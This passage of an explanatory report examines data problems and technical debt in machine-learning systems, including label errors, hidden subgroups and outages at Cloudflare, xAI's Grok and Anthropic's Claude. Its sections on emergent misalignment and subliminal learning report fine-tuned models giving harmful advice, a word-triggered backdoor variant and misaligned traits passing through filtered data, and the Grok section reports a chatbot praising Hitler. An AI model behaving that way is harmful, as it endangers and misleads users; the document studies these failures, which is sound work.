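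Joining two data sources can create an error that neither contains. A clean-energy team combined power plants' output with satellite images and had to assume what the plants' timestamps meant. The assumption was wrong, so the team matched images with output from other times. Relying on another program's output as a source is also a form of technical debt, because the program's owners may change that output without telling anyone.

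### Wrong labels in the test

People often treat test labels as the truth. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used a model's predictions to find labels that looked suspicious, then showed the examples to five online workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this standard an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of sketches. ImageNet, the best-known image collection, had 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000. (Tests of AI agents have a similar problem with faulty tasks, as in the customer-service test tau-bench.)

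A few wrong labels lower every model's score slightly. Wrong labels can also make the worse of two models look better if it has learned the labellers' habits. Suppose model A is right on 80% of the correctly labelled images and model B on 76%. On the mislabelled images, A repeats the wrong label 60% of the time and gives the true label 30% of the time, while B repeats the wrong label 20% of the time and gives the true label 70% of the time. A scores higher against the given labels, but B is right more often if more than about 9% of the images are mislabelled.

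| Share of labels that are wrong | Test score, A | Test score, B | True accuracy, A | True accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 79.4% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 64.8% | 70.0% | 74.8% |

If N is the share of wrong labels, the models are equally accurate when

0.80(1 − N) + 0.30N = 0.76(1 − N) + 0.70N,

which gives an N of about 9%. Above that B is the better model, but the test favours A by a growing margin, so a buyer who trusts the test will choose A.

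Real models show the same pattern. On ImageNet's mislabelled images alone, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Across all of ImageNet, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged, because only 2.9% of the images had a wrong label and a clear replacement. Northcutt and colleagues then raised that share by removing correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share reached about 9%.

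Their method probably exaggerates the reversal. It replaced an ImageNet label only if the workers chose the one that a ResNet-50 model had suggested, which favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's. The crossing point will also differ for every pair of models. Still, the insurance developer's 10–15% is in the range where a test could pick the wrong model, and many organisations have never measured their own error rate.

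### Subgroups hidden inside a label

A correct label can still lead to unexpected behaviour if it covers cases that differ in ways nobody recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained to find collapsed lungs and other conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, close to the published result for the method. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

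The radiologist then marked every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. About 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for the rest. It had apparently learned to detect the drain, much as the skin model detected ink. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed an alert. The overall AUC of 0.87 didn't show this gap because most of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated.

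Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. The first is for a specialist to list the important ones beforehand and label them in the test data. This showed that a hip-fracture model that found 98.1% of all fractures found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, but the method misses any subgroup the specialist hasn't thought of. The second is to look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, though a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to notice. The third is to have a computer group similar images and then compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in the group with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the group with many, so a person examining the groups would probably have spotted the drains. The same technique produced no useful groups on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

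*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a problem with grouping images automatically, which usually relies on the model's internal representation of them. Training pushes a model to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so images that differ in this way may end up in the same group even when the difference causes errors.

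### Narrow training, broad effects

In all these cases, the unexpected behaviour occurred in the task that the data was for. Training a language model on new data can also change its behaviour on subjects that the data never mentions.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no explanation. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or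 contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A developer could not have predicted this from the code alone. The broad misalignment did not appear when the researchers kept the insecure code but had users explicitly ask for it, for example for teaching. Someone reviewing only the answers would have found the two datasets identical. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the message, so tests without that word would have missed the problem.

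Other teams have reproduced the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations.

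Emergent misalignment may be more predictable than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representation of each text to measure, before any fine-tuning, how close 822 questions were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it later became, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and data. Predictions for a single question are probably weaker, because the scores were averaged over groups of up to 20 questions. A developer could still use the distance measure to decide which questions to test first. Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without altering the content. Changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%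 across their tests, though few developers would think of format as a safety matter.

The 6,000 examples were few compared with GPT-4o's earlier training data, but they made up the whole fine-tuning set, so the results do not mean that a few bad examples will corrupt a model. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a little further training on harmless examples reduced it. They also warn that their test questions may not predict harm in practice, and that most studies have used data written at least partly by other models.

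In a milder, public case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers, starting with GPT-5.1. The company found that training had accidentally rewarded creature metaphors in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the pattern to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. A slight tendency to understate risks could have spread in the same way and would have been much harder to notice than these harmless mentions of goblins.

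### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

Developers often train models on text that other models have written, after filtering out anything unwanted. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can pass on a trait even through filtered data, an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

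The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that fine-tuning on insecure code had made misaligned. Even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, almost 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the student trained on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter rejected 56% of these solutions for wrong answers or any hint of misalignment, but about 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned.

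The trait transfers because teacher and student began with the same parameters. Fine-tuning the teacher to have a trait shifts its parameters, which slightly alters everything it produces, including its numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers pushes its parameters in a similar direction, so it acquires the trait too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for small enough training steps, showing that imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait and will almost always move it closer. When the two models started from different parameters, the trait generally did not transfer.

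van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. After training on number lists from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump, one student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some animals became less popular instead of more. A statistical test that tried to distinguish one teacher's lists from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing, so a human inspector would have little chance.

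Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect vanished in their experiments when they retrained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. One student model named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 13% of the time without it, close to the original 9%. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small program that recognises handwritten digits. LoRA is also commonly used, and a tester who leaves out the system prompt could miss a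 trait that users will see.

Later studies found other ways for traits to pass between models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases could pass on a preference for an animal, strongly for two of the five animals tested. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers and another model's scores for them still picked up the scoring model's trait. The researchers detected no transfer when the two models had different bases. Mixing models from different families therefore seems a sensible precaution, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different designs through natural language.

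### Stale training data and stale reference data

Data that was accurate when collected can also become outdated. The consequences depend on whether the model's parameters contain the outdated information or the system looks it up in a file.

Stale training data leaves a model with outdated parameters. An interviewee told Sambasivan and colleagues that a model for the COVID-19 pandemic needed completely different assumptions on day 100 than on day 1, because the disease and people's behaviour had both changed. The remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. Because the whole pattern has changed, accuracy usually falls across many cases, so a team that keeps checking outcomes has a fair chance of noticing.

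Reference data is information that a system consults while it runs, such as a map or a list of drugs. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might look up a drug's maximum dose in a file before answering a nurse. If the manufacturer halves that dose and nobody updates the file, the assistant will report the old dose until someone corrects that one line, even if its developers retrain it.

A single stale record is harder to detect than a stale model. It hardly affects average accuracy, and the assistant may assign the same confidence to an old entry as to a new one. Tests before deployment will not reveal the problem if the record was current when they were run. People relying on the system need to know when someone last checked the specific record they are using, whether it describes a drug or a target, as in the strike on a school in Minab.

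### What the remedies catch

Dataset documentation records where data came from, who labelled it, under what conditions and what is missing. Two interviewees who worked in fish farming collected data in a remote Nordic sea and noted even the time of a lunch break, which later explained an anomaly and saved much of the dataset. Documentation is also the best defence against subliminal learning, since a record that a misaligned model wrote the numbers is useful even when the numbers look harmless. But people can document only what they notice, and nobody had thought to record the chest drains.

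Rules requiring documentation also need enforcement. Stumborg reports that the US Defense Department already required its data to be understandable and trustworthy, and that its policy called for cutting off funding to programmes that did not comply. None of the colleagues he asked had ever seen this happen.

Automated data checks compare each new batch of data with what the developers expect. They can catch a missing column, a thermometer that has switched to Fahrenheit or a GPS tracker that reports hourly instead of every five minutes. They are easy to run on every batch, so every serious system should have them. They are much worse at catching values that are wrong but plausible, such as a mistaken diagnosis, which has the same format as a correct one. More elaborate checks measure how far an input is from the training data. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification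 via Spectral Domain Analysis*, these checks find obvious outliers but are poor at detecting subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images, which can still make a model less accurate.

Version control keeps every earlier version of a dataset and records which model used which version. It doesn't prevent unexpected behaviour by itself, but it makes diagnosis much faster. If a model starts to behave oddly after an update, its developers can retrain it on the previous data and see whether the behaviour disappears. They should do this with several random seeds, since two copies trained on identical data may also behave differently. Version control of reference data also lets investigators see exactly what data the system had on the day of an accident. It cannot recall a model that is already in use, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that a diagnosis can come too late even for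 the next model.

Relabelling corrects errors directly, but doing it thoroughly takes a long time. Experts who rechecked a sample of ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues spent 67 seconds on each image. At that rate, one expert would need about 930 hours for all 50,000 images, compared with about 100 hours for the 5,440 that the computer had flagged. But checking only the flagged images would miss many problems. The experts judged 16% of the unflagged images in their sample to have a wrong or incomplete label, which would mean about 7,100 problems among all the unflagged images, over twice as many as the workers confirmed among the flagged ones. Many of these images deserved two labels, but about 1,400 would be plain mistakes, roughly as many as the flagging had found. Relabelling also would not have revealed the problem with the collapsed lungs, which could have arisen even if every label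 was correct.

### Would more data make curation unnecessary?

Some developers hope that collecting far more data will spare them most of this work, and for certain problems it does. If labellers mistake a random 20% of tiger pictures for various other animals, "tiger" is still by far the most common label for those pictures overall, and a model with enough of them will learn it. More varied data also reduces distribution shift. In the experiments on insecure code, mixing enough good examples in with the bad ones prevented the broad misalignment.

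Systematic mistakes don't cancel out. If labellers consistently call one kind of cheetah a leopard, training the model on a million more of their labels will reinforce the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that most of the errors in their ten test sets were systematic. A larger test set makes the score more precise without making the labels more accurate.

More data may only partly help with hidden subgroups. Ten times as many chest X-rays from the same source would include ten times as many untreated patients, and the model might well get better at recognising them. But 80% of the collapsed lungs would still have drains, so the overall score still wouldn't show any difference in performance between treated and untreated patients. A few hundred X-rays of untreated patients would reveal more about the danger than another 100,000 ordinary ones.

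In many high-stakes fields, more data is not available. About 74% of the people whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had to collect their own data from scratch, and some surveys, such as undersea ones, were too expensive to repeat. A team that can afford only a little more data has to work out which cases it is missing, and it can't do that without knowing what it already has.

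## How does technical debt in the software turn into surprises?

Even with well-curated data, a system can suffer from technical debt, the cost and risk of earlier shortcuts in its software. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping the first version of a program to going into debt. His team had rewritten the older parts of its investment-management software many times. He argued that a little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

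*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to apply Cunningham's debt metaphor to learned systems. These systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others that arise because data determines part of their behaviour. Before changing an ordinary function, an engineer can use a tool to list the code that depends on it. Similar tools for tracing data were far less common, so engineers could easily change a number without knowing who relied on it. Cunningham worried mainly that debt would slow work down. In a learned system, it also makes behaviour harder to predict, because a sensible change in one place can cause trouble somewhere else.

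### Entangled inputs and stacked models

Entanglement means that changing one input, setting or component of a learned system alters the effect of all the others, because training fits all the parameters together. Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. Suppose a hospital buys cheaper, less accurate thermometers, and its developers retrain the sepsis model on the new readings. The model will probably rely less on temperature and more on heart rate. A feverish patient on a drug that slows the heart may then get a much lower score than the old model would have given her, even if her own thermometer is accurate.

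A system that combines several models can get worse when one of them improves. Suppose three models vote on 100 cases. Each is wrong on ten cases, but no two are wrong on the same case, so the majority is always right. The developers then replace the first model with one that is wrong on only five cases, all of which the second model also gets wrong. If they test only the new model, they will see accuracy rise from 90% to 95% and miss that the accuracy of the vote has fallen from 100% to 95%.

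Developers also stack models by training one to correct another. A hospital might find that its sepsis model overstates children's risk by ten percentage points and train a small second model to subtract ten. If the first model's developers later fix the error, the second model will still subtract ten, making children's scores ten points too low. A third model that corrects the second one's scores for newborns would then be wrong too. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a stack can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They recommend giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, such as the patient's age, or building a separate model.

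*Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that retraining the second model after every change to the first doesn't always work. A more accurate first model can leave the second with a harder problem. If the second model can separate categories only with a straight line, and separating them in the first model's improved output requires a curve, the retrained model does worse than the one it replaced. A more flexible second model could learn the curve, but it may need more training examples than the team has.

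### A more accurate model and a silent alarm

An undeclared consumer is a program or team that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues think engineers will naturally use the most convenient signal available, especially near a deadline. For example, an engineer might use a risk score that a model writes to a shared log every hour.

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of getting worse within a day. Its owners discover that it overestimates this risk, since only 66% of patients who score about 0.72 get worse. They recalibrate the scores to match the real rates, so a patient who would have scored 0.72 now scores 0.66. The scores are more accurate, and the patients are still in the same order of risk. But two years earlier, an engineer on another team wrote a program that reads the scores from the log and pages a doctor whenever one exceeds 0.70.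 After the recalibration, the program no longer pages a doctor for this patient.

Suppose the recalibration lowers all the high scores by 0.06, and 15 of the 40 patients who used to trigger a page each week had scores between 0.70 and 0.76. Those 15 now score between 0.64 and 0.70, so pages drop to 25 a week. If about 67% of the 15 get worse, the doctors miss ten real warnings a week and avoid five false ones.

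Neither system appears to be broken. The owners of the model see its accuracy improve. The paging program reads valid numbers, compares them correctly with 0.70 and logs no errors. The doctors get fewer pages, as they would in a quiet week.

The engineer's reason for choosing 0.70 determines whether the missing pages are a mistake. If the hospital wanted pages only for patients with at least a 70% risk, the program had been paging doctors for too many patients, and the recalibration fixed that. If the engineer chose 0.70 because it produced about as many pages as the doctors could handle, the threshold should now be 0.64. Nobody can tell the reason from the number alone, and the engineer may no longer be there to explain it.

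Sculley and colleagues criticise passing such scores around as bare numbers. They would attach information about which model produced a prediction and how to use it. The paging program could then have stopped with an error when it received scores from an unfamiliar version, and somebody would have investigated. The model's owners can make the same mistake with their own thresholds, since a threshold set by hand may be wrong after the next retraining. Sculley and colleagues suggest having software recalculate these thresholds from fresh test data after each retraining.

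### Inputs that change and inputs nobody needs

Models can also depend on data from other systems. A network-defence model might use a reputation score for each visitor, supplied by another team, where a higher score means more risk. If that score has always been too high, the model will have learned to discount it. When the other team corrects the score, the model still discounts it and starts letting attackers through. Sculley and colleagues call such an input an unstable data dependency. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the input and switch to the new version only after testing it, although the frozen copy may become outdated.

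Some inputs to a model add risk but almost no accuracy. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that replaces its product numbers but keeps the old ones as inputs to its model to ease the transition. New products have only a new number, but many old products have both, and the model still relies on the old numbers for some of them. A year later, an engineer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model starts making errors on products that have not changed.

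Models accumulate unneeded inputs in several ways. An input becomes redundant when developers add a better one. A team in a hurry adds a bundle of inputs because the bundle as a whole improves the score. Researchers keep an input for a tiny gain in accuracy. Developers can find many of these inputs by retraining the model without each one in turn and checking whether it gets worse. But if two inputs carry the same information, removing either one alone makes no difference, so a developer who relies on this test may remove both and make the model much worse.

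A feedback loop arises when a model's output affects its future inputs. A bank that blocks every payment its fraud model flags won't find out which of those payments were honest, so it can't use the false alarms to train the next version. The bank could let through a small random sample of flagged payments, which costs money but provides the missing examples. Hidden loops connect separate systems through the outside world. In one example from Sculley and colleagues, two investment companies each use a model to predict share prices. A bug in one company's model changes its trades, which moves prices and so changes how the other company's model behaves. The second company couldn't find the cause by testing only its own software.

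### The code around the model

Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one package, which makes the package hard to replace. Preparing the data can involve a long series of downloads, joins and intermediate files that engineers have added one at a time. They may have to run the entire series to test a change to one step.

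Engineers often try out an idea by adding a switch to the working program instead of building a separate copy. Each experiment takes little work, but the switches stay in the program. Ten on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, and nobody has tested most of them. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. This kind of failure can happen without machine learning, but machine-learning teams run many experiments, which can leave many switches behind.

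Configuration settings tell the software which inputs, data and options to use. In a mature system they can take up many more lines than the code, and people tend to check them less carefully. Sculley and colleagues list typical complications: one input has wrong values from 14 to 17 September, another does not exist before 7 October, and a third is unavailable in live use, so the system needs two substitutes. An engineer who forgets one of these facts may train a faulty model without seeing an error message.

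### Cloudflare: a feature file that grew

Cloudflare routes and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, people visiting these sites saw error pages for about three hours, in what the company called its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traced the problem to a file used by a model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The file lists the model's inputs, called features. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of attack.

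At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of an effort to make its queries more secure and reliable. Users could now see the details of some underlying tables that had previously not appeared in the results. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name but did not specify which database to look in. It therefore began to return duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for up to 200. When a file with more than 200 entries arrived, the software crashed. (Doubling 60 gives only 120. Cloudflare says that the rows more than doubled, but not how the total passed 200.)

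Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one when it ran on an old part. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down at the same time by coincidence. The engineers restored an earlier version of the file at 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

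This was an unstable data dependency. The file relied on an assumption about the database that had been true for years, until an improvement to the database made it false. Better configuration checks might have prevented the outage. A decade earlier, Sculley and colleagues had recommended automatically checking basic facts about a configuration, and the number of features was first on their list. Cloudflare had a limit, but its software applied it only after the file had reached the machines handling traffic, where exceeding it caused a crash. If the company had checked the file before sending it out, it could have kept using the previous one. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users.

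Sites on an older version of the software stayed up, but every request got a bot score of zero, so a site that had chosen to block bots could have turned away real visitors. A hospital or an army might have more trouble with wrong output like this than with a crash, because people can see that a crashed system has failed.

### Grok: instructions that came back

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies to users on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code "upstream" of Grok had unexpectedly brought back instructions that its developers had marked as out of date. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

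The site *groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, in which xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update attached about a dozen old instructions to Grok's input. By removing instructions and observing the effect, xAI's engineers identified three as the main causes. These were to not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to respond to them.

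On this account, Grok's behaviour, like Knight Capital's loss, came from an abandoned code path. Developers had stopped using the instructions but had not deleted them, and an unrelated change reactivated them. Entanglement may have made the result harder to foresee. Someone who read the three instructions separately might have expected a chatbot that was rude or chatty, depending on the post, but probably not one that praised Hitler.

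The code path can explain why Grok's behaviour changed that night, but not why it became so extreme. Engadget notes that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, and an instruction to match the tone of a post does not explain these well. A few days earlier, Musk had also advertised an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers. The statement describes extensive testing before xAI releases changes, but doesn't explain how the code-path change got through. The model's training must also have affected how it responded to the old instructions, since many language models would not praise Hitler if asked to be engaging.

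### Claude: a workaround that hid a second bug

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's language model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the model.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, often several in a row for the same user | 4 September |
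| Wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Bug in the software that translates programs for those chips | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4–12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and two days later the share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour. The change was harmful only in combination with the fault, which had been there for more than three weeks, so anyone reviewing the change by itself would have had little reason to expect worse answers.

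The third fault comes closest to debt in Cunningham's sense. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that Claude sometimes left out the most probable next token when the temperature was zero. Different parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they believed was the root cause, and took the workaround out. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results.

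Repaying technical debt can therefore also cause surprises. The engineers were doing what Cunningham recommended, replacing a quick fix with a proper one, but the quick fix, by then eight months old, had a second effect that nobody knew about. The bug was also very hard to reproduce, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

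Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and may still give the right answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could examine. Anthropic says it has since developed more sensitive tests and will run them continuously on the servers its customers use. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, although it is slightly less efficient.

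In all three incidents, the companies blamed the software around the model. A talk published by USENIX (2021), an association of computing professionals, reports that machine-learning systems in use usually fail for ordinary reasons, such as inadequately tested releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. A buyer cannot prevent these failures by carefully testing a model and then freezing its parameters.

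### What researchers have measured

Much of the research on this kind of debt relies on expert opinion. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) listed 34 possible problems, such as failing to look for missing values or splitting the training and test data badly. They discussed these with nine practitioners from three Brazilian organisations in two sessions of about two hours. The practitioners voted to keep 30 and rated 24 of those as highly relevant, meaning at least five of the nine fully agreed. Fourteen of the 24 concerned pre-processing, which is cleaning and preparing data.

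Ximenes and colleagues conclude that pre-processing is the most critical stage, but this partly reflects their list, in which half of the 34 candidate problems were about pre-processing. The practitioners rated 14 of those 17 as highly relevant (82%), compared with four of the five surviving problems in data collection (80%) and five of seven in training (71%). With so few problems and practitioners, these shares are practically the same. The list also left out deployment and monitoring, because the researchers reasoned that those stages do not usually produce machine-learning code, but the Cloudflare, Grok and Claude incidents all happened after deployment.

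The practitioners' comments suggest that debt leads to surprises partly because the system keeps running. They rejected one candidate debt, failing to load any data, because the project would stop, and one of them called it a bug instead. Another had compared two models without realising that they came from different versions of a dataset. The results were poor, but the cause "wasn't immediately obvious because the model was working".

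Other researchers have looked for debt in the comments that programmers leave in their code, such as notes to improve something later. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) cites one such study, which covered five areas of machine learning and found that code for preparing data and generating models was the most prone to debt. This evidence from real programs supports Ximenes and colleagues. But programmers can comment only on shortcuts they know they have taken, so a model's owners won't leave a note about an undeclared consumer.

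AI agents may accumulate debt in new places, including their prompts, their memory and the tools they use. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 kinds of debt from an earlier review of 60 studies and worked out what each might look like in a system of agents. The table pairs some of the original kinds with their possible agent versions and gives the number of studies that mention each original kind.

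| Kind of debt | Studies (of 60) | Proposed form in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unstable data | 27 | Errors or gaps in a memory that agents share |
| Glue code | 18 | Fragile code for coordinating agents and tools |
| Abandoned experimental code | 11 | Old agents and tools still connected to the system |
| Hidden feedback loops | 9 | Agents that keep confirming one another's outputs |
| Undeclared consumers | 6 | An agent that relies on another's output format without any agreement |
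| Entanglement | 4 | Agents so dependent on one another that one change breaks many |

Tukur and colleagues settled on these pairs by having several members of their team review and discuss each one until they agreed. They did not measure how often any of these debts occurs in working agents. Their method also gave each old kind of debt one new form, so it was poorly suited to finding debts that older systems didn't have. The counts reflect how often researchers write about each debt, which may differ from how much trouble it causes. Undeclared consumers might appear in only six studies because they are rare, or because they are hard to find.

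Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, propose a way to track debt in agents over time. They score each part of a system, such as its prompts or its memory, from 0 (well controlled) to 1 (severe debt). If d is the current score, the next one is

(1 − φR)d + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE,

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at the nearer end. R is the effort spent on repayment, X the pressure to make changes, Q the share of changes made by shortcut and G the quality of the team's controls. V is how much the outside platform changes, for instance when a vendor updates its model, and E is how exposed the system is to those changes. The Greek letters set the strength of each effect.

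Suppose a prompt has a debt score of 0.40. If φ = 0.5 and R = 0.2, repayment reduces the old debt to 0.36. With α = 0.3, X = 0.8, Q = 0.5 and G = 0.5, the team's own shortcuts add 0.06. With ζ = 0.2, V = 0.5 and E = 0.8, the vendor's changes add 0.08. The score rises to 0.50 despite the team's repayments, and more than half of the new debt comes from the vendor. A team would have to estimate φ, α and ζ for itself, and Hydari and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulation rather than records from real systems.

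They also distinguish technical debt from what they call the stochastic tax, the recurring work of checking, retrying and correcting a system whose behaviour varies from run to run. Debt can add to this work, but removing all the debt would not eliminate it.

None of these studies measures whether machine-learning systems with more debt fail more often. For ordinary software, Hydari and colleagues cite research from 2015 that linked measured debt to repair costs and disrupted operations. The link seems likely to hold for machine-learning systems too, and the three incidents show specific ways it could. But companies chose to explain these incidents in public, and we can't tell from them how many systems carry the same debts without any trouble.

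### Is "debt" too loose a word?

Cunningham was writing about immature code, but later writers have applied the term "technical debt" much more broadly. *Managing Technical Debt* points out that teams take on debt in many ways and for many reasons, not all of them bad. The 31 kinds that Tukur and colleagues collected include biased algorithms, unclear requirements, known bugs and poor relations between colleagues. Under such a broad definition, almost any failure involves some kind of debt, so the claim that debt causes failures becomes impossible to test.

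Researchers disagree about what counts as technical debt. Simon and colleagues count inefficient algorithms only if the developers knew they were making a trade-off. Sculley and colleagues focus mostly on debt that nobody has noticed. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, finds it useful to ask whether a team took on the debt deliberately and whether that was prudent or reckless. He warns that the comparison with loans often misleads people, because shortcuts can start to slow a team down within weeks.

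The comparison with debt fails in another way for undeclared consumers. A borrower knows how much he owes and pays interest every month. The paging program was more like driving without insurance, because it caused the model's owners no trouble for two years and then did harm in a single day. Sculley and colleagues admit that the debt metaphor provides no strict metric, and that a team's speed isn't evidence of low debt, since moving fast often creates it.

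A team can check the individual mechanisms of technical debt more easily than it can measure the total, and a single number for the total is probably of little use at present. The team can count the programs that read its model's output, the inputs it could remove without loss, and the switches nobody has used for a year. Sculley and colleagues suggest similar questions, such as how precisely a team can measure the effect of a change and whether improving one model makes others worse.

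### Repayment

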